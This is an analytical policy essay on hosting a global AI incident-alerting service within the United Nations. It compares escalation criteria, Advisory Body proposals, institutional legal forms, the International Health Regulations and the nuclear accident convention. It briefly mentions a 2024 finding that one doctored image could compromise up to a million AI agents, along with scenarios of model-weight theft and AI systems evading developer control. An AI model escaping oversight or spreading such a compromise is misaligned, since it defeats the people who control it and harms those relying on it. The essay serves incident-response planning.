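# Where in the United Nations System a Global AI Alerting Function Could Sit

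## What an AI alerting function does and what it needs from a host

An AI alerting function is a standing service that receives reports of serious incidents involving artificial intelligence, checks them and warns governments. Other fields have had similar arrangements for decades. Governments report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization, and treaties on nuclear accidents require quick notice when radiation could cross a border. No organization with worldwide membership does this for AI. A developer in California may have to report an incident to the state's emergency office, and a company that sells in Europe may have to report to the European Union, but nobody is then responsible for warning all the other governments whose hospitals or banks use the same model.

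A company can train a model in one country and sell it in a second, and the model can do harm in a third, so each authority sees only part of what happened. The main difficulty, though, is time. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that coordination between countries takes hours to days. They compare this with a 2024 result by Gu and colleagues, in which a single doctored image could compromise up to a million AI agents as the attack spread from one agent to the next. Two incidents in 2026 made this a practical problem, one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An alerting service would need a host, meaning an organization to run it and answer for it. The United Nations is the obvious place to look, since almost every state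 belongs to it.

### The five steps

The work falls into five steps: receive, triage, decide, send and escalate.

Receiving begins when a state or a company sends the host a report, called a notification, and ends when the host has an open case with enough detail for somebody to judge it. It usually fails because no notification comes. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a record of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, a company that discloses an incident risks its reputation, lawsuits and attention from regulators. Incidents therefore surface mainly through journalists, social media and the courts, and a host that relies only on notifications will learn of some emergencies from the news.

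Triage is the first technical judgment of whether a report is credible, serious and international. The duty officer uses the open case to write a short assessment that states how sure she is. Often she will not be sure at all. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, the legal scholar Jon Truby expects many AI emergencies to look at first like an ordinary outage or security breach, and thinks AI's role may come to light late or never. Gomez and colleagues also found that incident reports seldom tie an event to a particular version of a model, so an analyst who sees three odd events in three countries may be unable to tell whether they share a cause.

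Someone with authority must then read the assessment and decide whether to warn governments, wait for more information or close the case. Waiting is dangerous because proof tends to arrive too late for a warning to be of much use.

If the decision is to warn, the host sends an alert, its own message to governments. An alert works only if someone reads it and knows what to do next. Every country therefore needs a contact point, a named office that answers at any hour. Many countries have little capacity to support such an office. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, counted about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, as Mediafax reported in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Plans also fail because nobody has rehearsed them, a complaint the experts in London made about both AI companies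 and public bodies. Truby wants authenticated analog channels, such as radio, kept in reserve in case the ordinary network is down or full of false messages during a crisis.

Some incidents call for more than a warning. Escalating a case means passing it to someone who can convene governments or get a company to withdraw a model, so that there is a joint response. Cases stall when nobody knows who is in charge. The Future Society describes a split that makes this worse, in which AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) have the expertise but no enforcement power, and the regulators with that power often cannot interpret what companies tell them.

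### Which incidents would qualify

Any host needs a threshold for issuing alerts, because governments would soon stop reading a service that warned them about every faulty chatbot and would have little use for one that waited for a catastrophe. Experts have not yet agreed even on what counts as an incident. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, separates an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Truby sets a much higher bar for an "AI emergency," which he defines as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and exceeds what any single country can handle. He adds that suspicion of AI involvement should be enough, so that governments can act before forensic work is finished.

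Gomez and colleagues turn such definitions into a procedure. They reviewed the EU's AI Act, its code of practice for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 (a law on the most advanced models), along with the incident rules of aviation, nuclear safety, public health and finance. Their procedure first limits the international level to incidents that a national response cannot handle, so even a grave incident stays domestic if one state can detect and contain it alone. A national response may fall short because people in several countries have already been harmed, or because harm that is still local is spreading through other countries and has to be stopped there. One country may also have suffered permanent damage to something others depend on, such as a financial dataset that foreign systems use.

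Their eight criteria form a flowchart. The user first checks whether the event is in scope, allowing for doubt about AI's role, and whether it is on a short list of threats that justify immediate escalation. If it is not on that list, the user measures the harm so far, adds up smaller related events within a moving time window, traces how harm could spread and looks for irreversible damage. A separate criterion covers near misses.

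The flowchart leads to one of three outcomes:

- **Escalate:** governments mobilize together, because harm or the means of containing it lies in more than one country.
- **Alert:** governments or developers receive information or help. This fits a state that lacks the expertise to investigate or cannot compel a foreign developer to fix its product, a case in which no single party holds all the data, and a failed safeguard that other companies may also be relying on.
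- **No action:** the incident does not warrant an international response. A host would still have to keep the report, because several small incidents with a common cause can together cross the threshold.

A UN host would have to send a message under both "alert" and "escalate", but only "escalate" would also require it to bring governments together, which is much more to ask of an office with a duty roster.

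The researchers tested the flowchart on ten documented cases from the public AI Incident Database. They chose cases from four high-risk areas (manipulation and psychological harm, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattack) and added awkward ones, such as poisoned training data and AI agents that interact with each other. For each case, they worked out whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which point in the flowchart, and what evidence people had at the time. They then altered the facts to see when the answer changed.

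Most importantly, Gomez and colleagues propose that some events trigger an immediate report even without confirmed harm. Their examples are the theft of a model that could greatly help an attacker, a system that has evaded its developer's control, and expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If thieves copy the weights of a powerful model, the files of numbers that make it work, the developer can see the files leave but cannot see what the thieves do with them. Under a rule that requires a confirmed death or a disabled power grid, the developer would have nothing to report until the damage was severe and perhaps permanent.

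The tests also exposed other gaps. Rules that treat each incident separately miss harms that build up from many small events, and large-scale manipulation is the clearest example. Legal wording is also hard to apply under time pressure. The EU definition of a serious incident includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a duty officer cannot measure such breaches quickly. The Pravda/Doppelgänger disinformation campaign, which the researchers link to Russian military intelligence, produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services, investigative journalists and media auditors found it, so a host that relied on companies alone would have missed it.

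Ten cases are enough to reveal gaps of this kind but too few to show how often the criteria would produce a false alarm. That matters because the researchers deliberately lean toward caution. When the consequences are unclear and the harm may be irreversible, they rate the incident as severe until someone shows otherwise. They draw on an argument from environmental economics that it is worth accepting some loss to keep options open while better information is on its way. A host that followed this approach would occasionally warn every government in the world about minor incidents. The researchers also leave the threshold values adjustable, so that users can apply their own tolerance for risk. A single worldwide service could hardly run on 193 different settings, so somebody would have to negotiate a common one. The researchers do not settle which institution should apply the criteria, but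 they conclude that the search for patterns across companies needs a central body.

### The calls for a global coordinator

Truby proposed that governments name a global coordinator who can convene them quickly, with support from technical experts, police and disaster specialists. His article first appeared in the American magazine TIME in December 2025, and Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) quoted it as new that month. The phrase "designated global coordinator", which now circulates without his name, comes from an unsigned rewording of the article, Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*. Truby would place the system within the United Nations, though he did not say in which part, because an emergency will cross the lines between alliances and because countries without advanced AI capacity need help that rival coalitions may not give them. He explicitly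 wanted no new super-agency, only a plan that coordinates powers governments already have. A second TIME article, which the Centre for International Law summarized in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, goes further and calls for a single authorized channel for communication and containment if a system escapes human control.

Naked Capitalism objected that the first article treats panic as the real danger, rather than the failure of systems that nobody can quickly repair. The objection is partly right, because a warning does not repair a failed system. But a hospital that learns early about a faulty model can switch to manual procedures, so there is still reason to have an alerting function.

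*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes a bigger institution, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which would support common standards for incident reporting and give governments a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. Chesterman and Hall both took part in the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from October 2023 to autumn 2024. They would let a coalition of willing states begin without waiting for unanimity, which they say would mean paralysis. Secretary-General António Guterres has been less specific. At a summit in Barbados in the autumn of 2026, he called on member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. None of these proposals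 describes a duty desk that could send a warning immediately.

Some proposals would place the function outside the United Nations. The London think tank Chatham House considers the international network of AI safety institutes the most likely home for rapid-response teams, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with the leading companies. The proposed alert system between the United States and China, mentioned in Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, would link only the two leading AI powers.

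### The United Nations in outline

A proposal to place the alerting function in the United Nations has to specify which part, because the UN is made up of separate bodies with no single chain of command. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can create new bodies, called subsidiary organs, but with few exceptions its resolutions are only recommendations to governments. The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every state. Five of its members hold a veto, including the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are.

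The Secretariat is the UN's own staff under the Secretary-General. It carries out what the Assembly and the Council ask of it, and the Assembly approves its budget. The specialized agencies are separate organizations. Each has its own treaty, members and funding, and is linked to the UN by an agreement under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. The Secretary-General cannot give orders to a specialized agency such as the World Health Organization. A few bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, work closely with the UN but are not specialized agencies, and are called related organizations.

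The main candidates for host come from different parts of this structure.

- **A new office** could sit inside the Secretariat or stand on its own treaty, and the legal form would decide what duties it could impose on states.
- **The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET)** is the Secretariat's technology office and grew out of the post of technology envoy. Chatham House suggests that it could draw up protocols for AI incidents that cross borders.
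- **The International Telecommunication Union (ITU)** is the specialized agency for telecommunications and digital technology. It also runs the AI for Good summit, where its head spoke of "a race against time", as Larson (2024) reported in *Humanity in 'race against time' on AI*.
- **The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** (the Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. It held its first meeting in March, according to The Manila Times' *The need for AI governance more urgent than ever* (2026).

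The resolution that created the Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that could discuss an alerting function but could hardly run one. The UN also has round-the-clock watch rooms, and in 2014 it assembled a temporary mission against Ebola within weeks. Either might provide a component of an alerting function or a model for one.

### Five tests for a host

The first test of a host is universal legitimacy, meaning that every government has a say in it and would take its warning seriously. Chesterman and Hall concede that the UN moves slowly but stress that every country has a seat there, which is not true of any club of powerful states. This matters most for countries that use AI without building it, since they would otherwise depend on a foreign government choosing to warn them.

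Speed means the hours between a notification and an alert, including on holiday weekends. It depends on having staff on shift and on how many people must approve the text. Chatham House judges that consensus-driven meetings are too slow during an emergency, though they can settle the common language beforehand. A host could therefore pass this test only if member states agreed on the rules in advance and then left each decision to an official.

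Political exposure is the ease with which a government can delay, soften or punish an alert. An alert about AI will often point to a company, and through it to the state where it is based, which may pay a large share of the host's budget. The disputes over the origin of Covid-19, which Chatham House recalls, show how quickly a technical finding can become a diplomatic quarrel. It would help if the host could warn of a danger without assigning blame, as civil aviation accident investigators do.

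A host also needs technical staff, employed or reachable at night, who can read system logs and tell the theft of a model from an ordinary break-in. Such people are scarce, and AI companies pay them well. The host could borrow them from the safety institutes, but most institutes belong to a small number of governments, so relying on them would make the host less independent.

The last test is whether the host has legal power to obtain information. Chatham House observes that private companies control most of what is known about how AI systems behave and fail. A host may have the right only to receive what others choose to send, the right to ask questions, or the much stronger right to compel answers. Existing reporting duties are to other authorities. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and SB 53 directs reports to California's Office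 of Emergency Services. Unless those authorities agree to pass the reports on, a UN host with universal membership and round-the-clock staff could still know less about AI incidents than a California state agency.

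## What the UN's advisory body proposed on AI emergencies and what it left out

In December 2023, the UN's advisory body proposed a global capacity to monitor AI risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses, which is close to an AI alerting function. Nine months later, it asked only that governments tell each other about serious incidents at a twice-yearly meeting.

The Secretary-General selected the 38 members of the High-level Advisory Body on AI from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and they served in a personal capacity. Under their terms of reference, they were invited to work out the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency, but had to respect existing UN structures and avoid duplicating them.

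### Function 6 in the interim report

The interim report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), listed seven functions that one institution, or several together, would have to perform. Function 6 was to "monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response". The body's members feared that AI would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, help attackers reach critical infrastructure and let bots damage markets and public institutions with harmful information. They did not rule out a rogue system escaping human control. Because such tools can cross borders instantly, they concluded that the capacity to monitor, report and respond quickly had to exist at the global level. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that a new organizational structure should handle coordination and supervision.

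The advisory body drew on three models. For reporting, it pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which states reassure each other about nuclear safety and security, and to the World Health Organization's disease surveillance. The third model was "macroprudential" supervision in central banking, which monitors the stability of the whole financial system as well as the health of single banks. The AI version would be "techno-prudential" and would bring together countries' domestic frameworks.

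These models serve different purposes. Disease surveillance collects reports of particular events, which is what an alerting function does. A macroprudential supervisor looks for weak points before anything has gone wrong, such as many banks holding the same risky asset. The equivalent for AI might be many hospitals depending on the same AI system. A host could use both kinds of information, but the members did not explain who would receive a report, how quickly anyone would read it or what would happen next.

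A table in the advisory body's interim report divides the seven functions into fifteen smaller ones and gives each a possible timeframe. Scientific assessment and horizon scanning would need six to twelve months. The tasks that belong to Function 6 are in the slowest group, at more than 36 months, which means no earlier than the end of 2026 when counted from December 2023. One of these tasks, "stabilization and response", covers a shared emergency capacity, including off-switches.

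This table had no separate row for incident reporting. The closest item was a mechanism for sharing information while protecting commercial and national security secrets, which the members listed under "enforcement", together with dispute resolution and liability. I think this was the proposal's first mistake.

Assigning a duty officer to monitor an inbox is a far smaller task than building a global off-switch, but the table gave both the same timeline. Its estimates for the easier tasks were also optimistic, since the Panel, which now does the scientific assessment, first met 27 months after the interim report appeared.

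### The responses of early 2024

Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and several colleagues had already proposed a Global AI Observatory in July 2023 through the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. Among other tasks, it would maintain a standardized database of AI incidents and a register of important AI systems. They had in mind something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compiles evidence for governments, so the database would have been more useful to policymakers than to staff on call for emergencies.

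Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, suggested a UN AI Observatory in its submission on the interim report. The observatory would track harms, near misses and incidents across borders, adding to the work of national and private trackers. Apollo expected this to help governments respond quickly and jointly to critical incidents. It also wanted the observatory to run a protected communication channel between national bodies such as the AI safety institutes. Apollo meant the channel mainly for new safety measures, but it could also carry alerts. However, a country with no institute would have no one to receive them unless it named another contact point, and Apollo thought it unlikely that every country would have robust testing within five years.

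A workshop in London on 28 February 2024 was more skeptical. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, ran it jointly with the Advisory Body and a British research programme. Wendy Hall, a member of the Advisory Body, chaired it, and the participants included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Human Rights Watch. The society's staff wrote the summary, *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (2024), which does not commit any participant. It calls the UN's role in AI incidents important but raises two objections to Function 6.

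One objection was that it was unclear what counted as an AI incident. AI can be used in any field, so a self-driving car crash might be a matter for transport investigators as much as for an AI body. Often AI only worsens an existing harm, such as misinformation or cyberattacks. The interim report also left open whether near misses would count. The other objection was that governments did not know what reporting to the UN was for or whether regulation and enforcement would follow, and people report more readily when they know what will happen to the report.

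The Royal Society staff recorded a preference for strengthening the regulators that already handle fields such as health and biological weapons. A UN body could be a hub that passes knowledge to response units without leading the response. Anonymous channels might encourage companies to come forward.

The complaint about purpose was fair, and any future host will have to answer it. The case for relying on existing regulators is less convincing. A health regulator can deal with a faulty diagnostic device, but if one general-purpose model fails in a hospital and a bank in the same week, the health regulator and the bank supervisor may each see only part of the problem. Even according to the summary, lessons from other sectors may not carry over to general-purpose AI. A hub that passes knowledge to response units is also close to an alerting function. The objection was mostly to the UN taking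 command in an emergency, which a warning service would not have to do.

In *AI Global Governance*, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) reviewed seventeen institutions and proposals as possible models. They wrote for two civil society groups, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law, and relied mainly on public documents and a few interviews. They rejected the IAEA as a model for Function 6. The agency both promotes and polices nuclear energy, and they found that it had failed to respond in time to the Fukushima disaster. They preferred the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, which they thought responded promptly and well to Covid-19.

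Their point about the IAEA's double role would apply to any host that also promotes AI. Fukushima is weaker evidence, at least for an alerting function, because the interim report had cited the IAEA for its reporting practices and the complaint is largely about emergency response. The sequence Canales and colleagues proposed is more useful. They would have the UN first settle which risks to cover and set up monitoring that could gather information in real time, then add a response mechanism once governments had reached more agreement. They placed risk monitoring among the most urgent of all the proposed tasks.

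None of these responses asked the Advisory Body to drop the subject of incidents, but the final report cut Function 6 back further than any of them had suggested.

### What the final report kept

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (September 2024), made seven recommendations, none of them for an emergency service. Recommendation 2 proposed a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance on the margins of existing UN meetings. Its purposes included the voluntary sharing of significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond" (point (c)).

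This is a sensible threshold, close to the first step in the procedure of Gomez and colleagues. But it is useless as a warning, because an incident has already overwhelmed some country's agencies by the time a government describes it, and the next meeting may be months away. Companies and rival governments would also take part in the dialogue, which gives a government good reason to keep an embarrassing incident to itself.

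The Advisory Body made even this modest proposal tentatively. In a later passage, it wrote that the dialogue could become a place to share incidents "over time", and it mentioned thresholds for reporting them as a possible subject for workshops. It again compared such sharing to the practices of the IAEA and to disease surveillance. But the World Health Organization receives reports of outbreaks all year round, which a meeting held every six months cannot do.

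Recommendation 7 was for an AI office in the Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General. The members wanted it "light and agile" and described it as the "glue" between their other proposals. It would support the scientific panel and the dialogue, talk to companies and civil society, and advise the Secretary-General. A list of possible work for its first year includes a taxonomy of risks, a review of AI policies around the world and a map of the organizations involved. A steering committee would review progress every three months. The list does not include a procedure for receiving notifications, contact points or on-call staff.

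In the same report, the members still wrote that AI governance must span the globe to detect and respond to incidents that cross jurisdictions. They explained their restraint in paragraphs 181 and 182. Their consultations had shown that "the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had not been made, and that member states had little desire for an expensive new organization. The members therefore concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

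This reasoning wrongly treats the four powers as inseparable. Verification means checking whether a state or company is telling the truth, and enforcement means making it obey. Both are expensive and intrude on sovereignty. A service that receives notifications and sends alerts can start with the first power alone, and the report contains no separate argument against that.

The Advisory Body's own report included a less demanding precedent, the Financial Stability Board. The G20, a group of large economies, created the board in 2009 to monitor and warn about risks to the international financial system. The Advisory Body praised it as nimble and noted that it works without a treaty. The board's membership is too small to meet the test of universal legitimacy, and it monitors slow-building risks more than sudden emergencies. Still, it shows that an international body can issue warnings without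 the power to inspect or punish. The Advisory Body drew on it only when discussing an institution that might be needed later.

### When the authors would think again

That discussion is at the end of the report, under the heading "An international AI agency?". The Advisory Body did not recommend such an agency at the time, but it listed what one might do, including most of Function 6. The agency could receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse and coordinate emergency responses to AI safety incidents. It could also set safety standards and verify that states met their obligations. Incident reporting had thus become one part of a large institution that might never be created.

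The members would reconsider if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They gave three possible thresholds:

- developers might be on the way to building AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- someone might deploy systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state
- AI systems might show signs of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in the systems of 2024

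The first of these is very low if read literally, because it requires only the "prospect" of such systems. The same advisers had written in 2023 that they could not rule out a rogue AI escaping control. A delegate who wanted an agency could have argued that the condition was met on the day of publication, and opponents could have disputed this for years. The report names no one to decide whether the condition has been met, and it leaves any decision to begin a formal process to member states.

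In the meantime, the members suggested a "watching brief", in which experts would monitor emerging risks and the scientific panel would commission research on the question for its quarterly digests. But the best evidence that a system is hard to control, or that nobody can say who deployed it, may well come from incidents. Governments would have to decide whether to create a body to collect incident reports before they had those reports. The members recognized part of this problem, warning that if the world waited for a threat to emerge, "any response will come too late".

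### What governments adopted

Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024, days after the final report came out. They committed to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The compact does not include the voluntary sharing of incidents, which was all that remained of Function 6.

In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the General Assembly made the dialogue an annual event, where the Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year, and limited it to non-military matters. Its themes include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in national capacity, human rights and the compatibility of countries' rules. A government could raise an incident under the first theme, but the Assembly did not ask governments to do so and set up no procedure for it. It also did not give the dialogue duty staff who could receive a notification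 between meetings.

The Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. Discussing incidents there would have been too late to warn anyone about an event in March, for example. Guterres was still calling for a framework on AI risks that autumn, which suggests the Geneva meeting had not produced one. The Secretariat did get its technology office, ODET, but with a remit much wider than AI.

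### The reasons two years later

One of the Advisory Body's reasons, that nobody had made the case for reporting, now looks weak. In early 2024, Royal Society staff observed that companies did not have to share information to take part in the AI market, unlike in international aviation. Since then, the European Union and California have introduced reporting duties for developers of advanced models. Gomez and colleagues have also produced criteria that deal with near misses and with doubt about AI's role, two of the points on which participants in the London workshop had found Function 6 unclear. Reports and a method for sorting them now exist, at least in part, but there is still no worldwide channel for sending the results.

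Hall, a member of the advisory body who chaired the London workshop, has since joined Chesterman in calling for an international agency. This may not be a change of mind, since members did not have to endorse every point in the final report.

The judgment about appetite has held up much better. In 2025, the Assembly created a panel of experts and an annual dialogue, but gave neither power over companies or states. Governments have not yet agreed to Guterres's call for independent oversight. Anyone who proposes a large agency with inspectors still has to explain why member states would pay for it and admit its inspectors.

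That argument is weaker against a small alerting function. Keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes four or five people working ordinary hours, plus a few more to cover holidays and illness. Technical analysts and contact points in poor countries would add to the cost. Even so, the total would be modest compared with the cost of the agency that the Advisory Body had in mind when it wrote about expense.

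The hope of getting results within a year was too optimistic, even for light institutions. The Assembly appointed the Panel about seventeen months after the final report, and the first Dialogue was scheduled for five months after that. A treaty-based agency would very likely have taken even longer.

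## Legal forms for a UN alerting body and the duties each can impose

A General Assembly resolution could create an AI alerting desk but could not oblige any government to report to it. A duty to report would require a treaty or a binding Security Council decision. The host's legal form also determines who can delay an alert, who pays the staff and how well the host can keep a company's secrets.

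### The four forms

The simplest form is an office in the Secretariat, such as ODET. Under the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General appoints its staff (Article 101), who may not take instructions from any government (Article 100). But they take instructions from the Secretary-General, whom the Assembly can appoint only on the Security Council's recommendation. The United States or China could therefore veto a second term for a Secretary-General whose staff issued an alert about one of its companies.

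The Assembly could instead create a subsidiary organ under Article 22, which lets it set up any body it considers necessary for its work. This would normally need only a simple majority, although budget decisions take two-thirds. The Assembly created UNICEF this way in 1946. The Secretary-General could not close such a body on his own authority, and the Assembly could use the resolution to let a duty officer send an alert without asking anyone's permission.

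A specialized agency takes much more work to create, because governments have to negotiate and ratify a treaty. The UN can start those negotiations under Article 59. The UN's Economic and Social Council then makes an agreement with the agency under Article 63, which the Assembly has to approve. Article 57 reserves this status for organizations with wide responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields, which is broad enough for AI. Once the agency exists, the Assembly can only examine its administrative budget and make recommendations.

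The IAEA is the main example of a related organization. Its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in July 1957. According to *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) in the NPT Briefing Book, the agency reports to the General Assembly every year and must notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence. Reporting directly to the Council would be useful for an AI alerting body if an incident involved weapons, but it would also draw more of the body's work into great-power politics.

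| Form | Founding act | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Who can instruct or close it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat office | Decision of the Secretary-General or the Assembly, within the approved budget | Secretary-General | All UN members, plus donors | Secretary-General, or the Assembly through mandate and budget | ODET |
| Subsidiary organ | Assembly resolution under Article 22 | Depends on the resolution; for UNICEF, the Secretary-General after consulting its board | UN budget, donors or both; for UNICEF, donors only | The Assembly | UNICEF |
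| Specialized agency | Treaty, then an agreement under Articles 57 and 63 | Its member states | Its member states, plus donors | Its member states | World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Related organization | Treaty, then a separate agreement with the UN | For the IAEA, its Board, with the approval of all members | Its member states, plus donors | Its member states; the IAEA's Board controls the head | IAEA |

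The IAEA's Director General works under the authority and control of its Board of Governors. The outgoing Board gives seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the leading member in any region the ten do not cover. All the members then elect 22 more. An AI agency with the same rules would almost always have the United States and China on the board that controls its head. This might persuade them to join, but it would also give them an obvious place to object to an alert, so the treaty would have to let the head send alerts without a Board vote.

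### Why a resolution leaves notification voluntary

The General Assembly can bind governments on the UN's internal affairs, such as each state's share of the budget, but under Article 10 of the Charter it can only make recommendations on what they disclose about events at home. A body the Assembly creates cannot have more power over states than the Assembly itself. The Security Council could impose a reporting rule under Article 25, but any permanent member could veto it.

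An Assembly resolution could still set out a standard form for notifications, ask every state to name a contact point, and instruct the Secretary-General to keep a desk open at night. Governments would probably use the service when an attack came from abroad and they wanted help. But if the problem began at a domestic company or in the government's own security services, the government would have good reason to delay reporting it and would not break any rule by doing so.

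A treaty can found an agency without obliging its members to share information. Under Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, each member "should" share whatever information it judges would be helpful. Governments added a firm duty to report accidents only in 1986, in a separate convention adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

The duty to notify and the office that receives the notifications can therefore come from different legal acts. Governments could keep a small office in the Secretariat and adopt a short treaty that obliges them to notify it, which would partly remove the need to choose between a light office and a binding duty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent, since it requires its parties to immediately inform each other or the UN Secretary-General if they discover something in space that could endanger astronauts.

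### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are the most useful model for an AI alerting function, because they cover every step from a local report to a worldwide alarm. They have 197 parties, slightly more than the UN has members. Under Article 4, each government designates a national focal point that the WHO can reach at all times, and the WHO maintains its own contact points.

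The main duty, in Article 6, is for a government to assess health events on its territory with a standard decision chart and notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if an event may be a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The English text in Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, a Dutch government treaty notice, shows that the latest amendments kept this rule.

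The 24 hours run from the assessment, not the event, so a government that assesses slowly can report late without missing the deadline. An AI rule would be stronger if its deadline ran from when an authority first received a credible report.

Article 7 covers unexpected or unusual events "irrespective of origin or source". If someone used an AI model to help create a pathogen, the state where the outbreak began would already have to report the disease, though perhaps not what it knew about the model. When a government lacks the information to complete the decision chart, Article 8 asks it to keep the WHO informed and consult the organization anyway. This would often apply to AI incidents, whose cause may stay unclear for days.

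Under Article 9, the WHO may act on reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as journalists or doctors, but it must first assess them and try to verify them with that government. Other governments must also tell the WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, if they find imported or exported cases, disease carriers or contaminated goods that are evidence of a risk abroad. Under an equivalent AI rule, a country whose hospitals had trouble with a model could report it even if a company elsewhere had built it.

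Under Article 10, a government has 24 hours to reply to or acknowledge a WHO request to verify an unofficial report, and to provide the information it has. If the government declines the WHO's offer to work together and the danger is great enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. The WHO has no right to enter a laboratory or seize records, but a government cannot stop a warning by staying silent. The power to warn without a government's cooperation would be very valuable to a body hosting an AI alerting function.

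The rules on sharing also encourage governments to report early. Under Article 11, the WHO generally holds back what a government has notified until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or finds that the situation calls for wider action. It must consult the government before sharing the information, but does not need its consent. This restriction does not apply to information from unofficial sources, so a government that reports early gets more protection than one that waits until the press reports the event.

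Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency. He consults the affected state, and if they cannot agree within 48 hours, he turns to a committee of experts. The state may present its views to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting. The Director-General then makes the final decision, which neither the committee nor the state can veto. He can issue recommendations to governments with the decision, but these are not binding.

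This procedure protects the decision from politics, but it would be too slow for some AI incidents. It allows 24 hours to verify a report and another 48 for any disagreement about it, so three days can pass before the committee becomes involved. The WHO can send confidential information to governments sooner. An AI host should rely on similar early warnings and could leave the formal declaration for later.

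#### How the rules came to bind almost everyone

The Health Regulations bind states by default, whereas most treaties bind only states that actively join them. A regulation or amendment adopted by the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, takes effect for every state that does not reject it or enter a reservation in time. States now have ten months to reject an amendment, which otherwise takes effect after twelve months.

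The General Assembly cannot use this method, because the power comes from the WHO's constitution. An AI agency could use it only if governments first wrote the same power into its founding treaty. It might then be better for them to put the list of reportable AI incidents in an annex that they could revise this way, because the list would need frequent changes.

The latest amendments to the International Health Regulations show the limits of binding states by default and letting them opt out. The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. They added a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert and required each state to have a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. They also set up a committee to help states follow the rules, but not to punish them. Eleven states rejected the amendments, including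 the United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven of them said they first needed parliamentary approval. A state that rejects an amendment stays under the earlier text, so the WHO now has to apply different rules to different countries.

Governments also rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", which would have covered events too small to count as an international emergency. This is discouraging for an AI alerting function, because most of its work would be issuing warnings below that level.

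### The 1986 nuclear accident convention

The nuclear rules are much shorter. The Centre for International Law's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) has 17 articles, and the main duty takes only a few lines. Article 1 applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release may cross a border and affect another state's safety. It covers the activities of governments and of companies under their jurisdiction.

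Article 2 obliges the state to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and the countries that may be affected of what happened, when and where, but sets no deadline in hours. The state can notify those countries directly or through the agency. It must then promptly send the more detailed information listed in Article 5, including the assumed or established cause, the likely course of the accident, the weather and the protective measures under way. Because the state has to send only what it has at the time and add more as the emergency develops, it cannot justify waiting for a complete report.

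An AI version could ask for the model and version, the kind of failure, the countries where customers use the model and any known way to contain the problem. The affected countries would be harder to identify than after a radiation release, when wind and distance help to show which are at risk. A general-purpose model may have customers everywhere, so for many incidents the only safe choice would be to list every state as affected.

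Article 4 gives the IAEA a very different role from the WHO's. The agency must immediately pass any notification it receives to the parties, its member states and any other state that may be affected, without first deciding whether the accident is serious enough. This removes a possible source of delay and political pressure, but it relies on the notifying state to judge the event correctly. The convention also has no procedure for unofficial reports, so if a government stays silent, the agency has nothing to pass on under Article 4.

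For AI, a host that relayed notifications without checking them would be fast but could send governments many mistaken reports, while one that assessed every report first could warn them too late. A sensible compromise would be to send urgent notifications to all contact points immediately, clearly labelled as unchecked by the host, and to send the assessment when it was ready.

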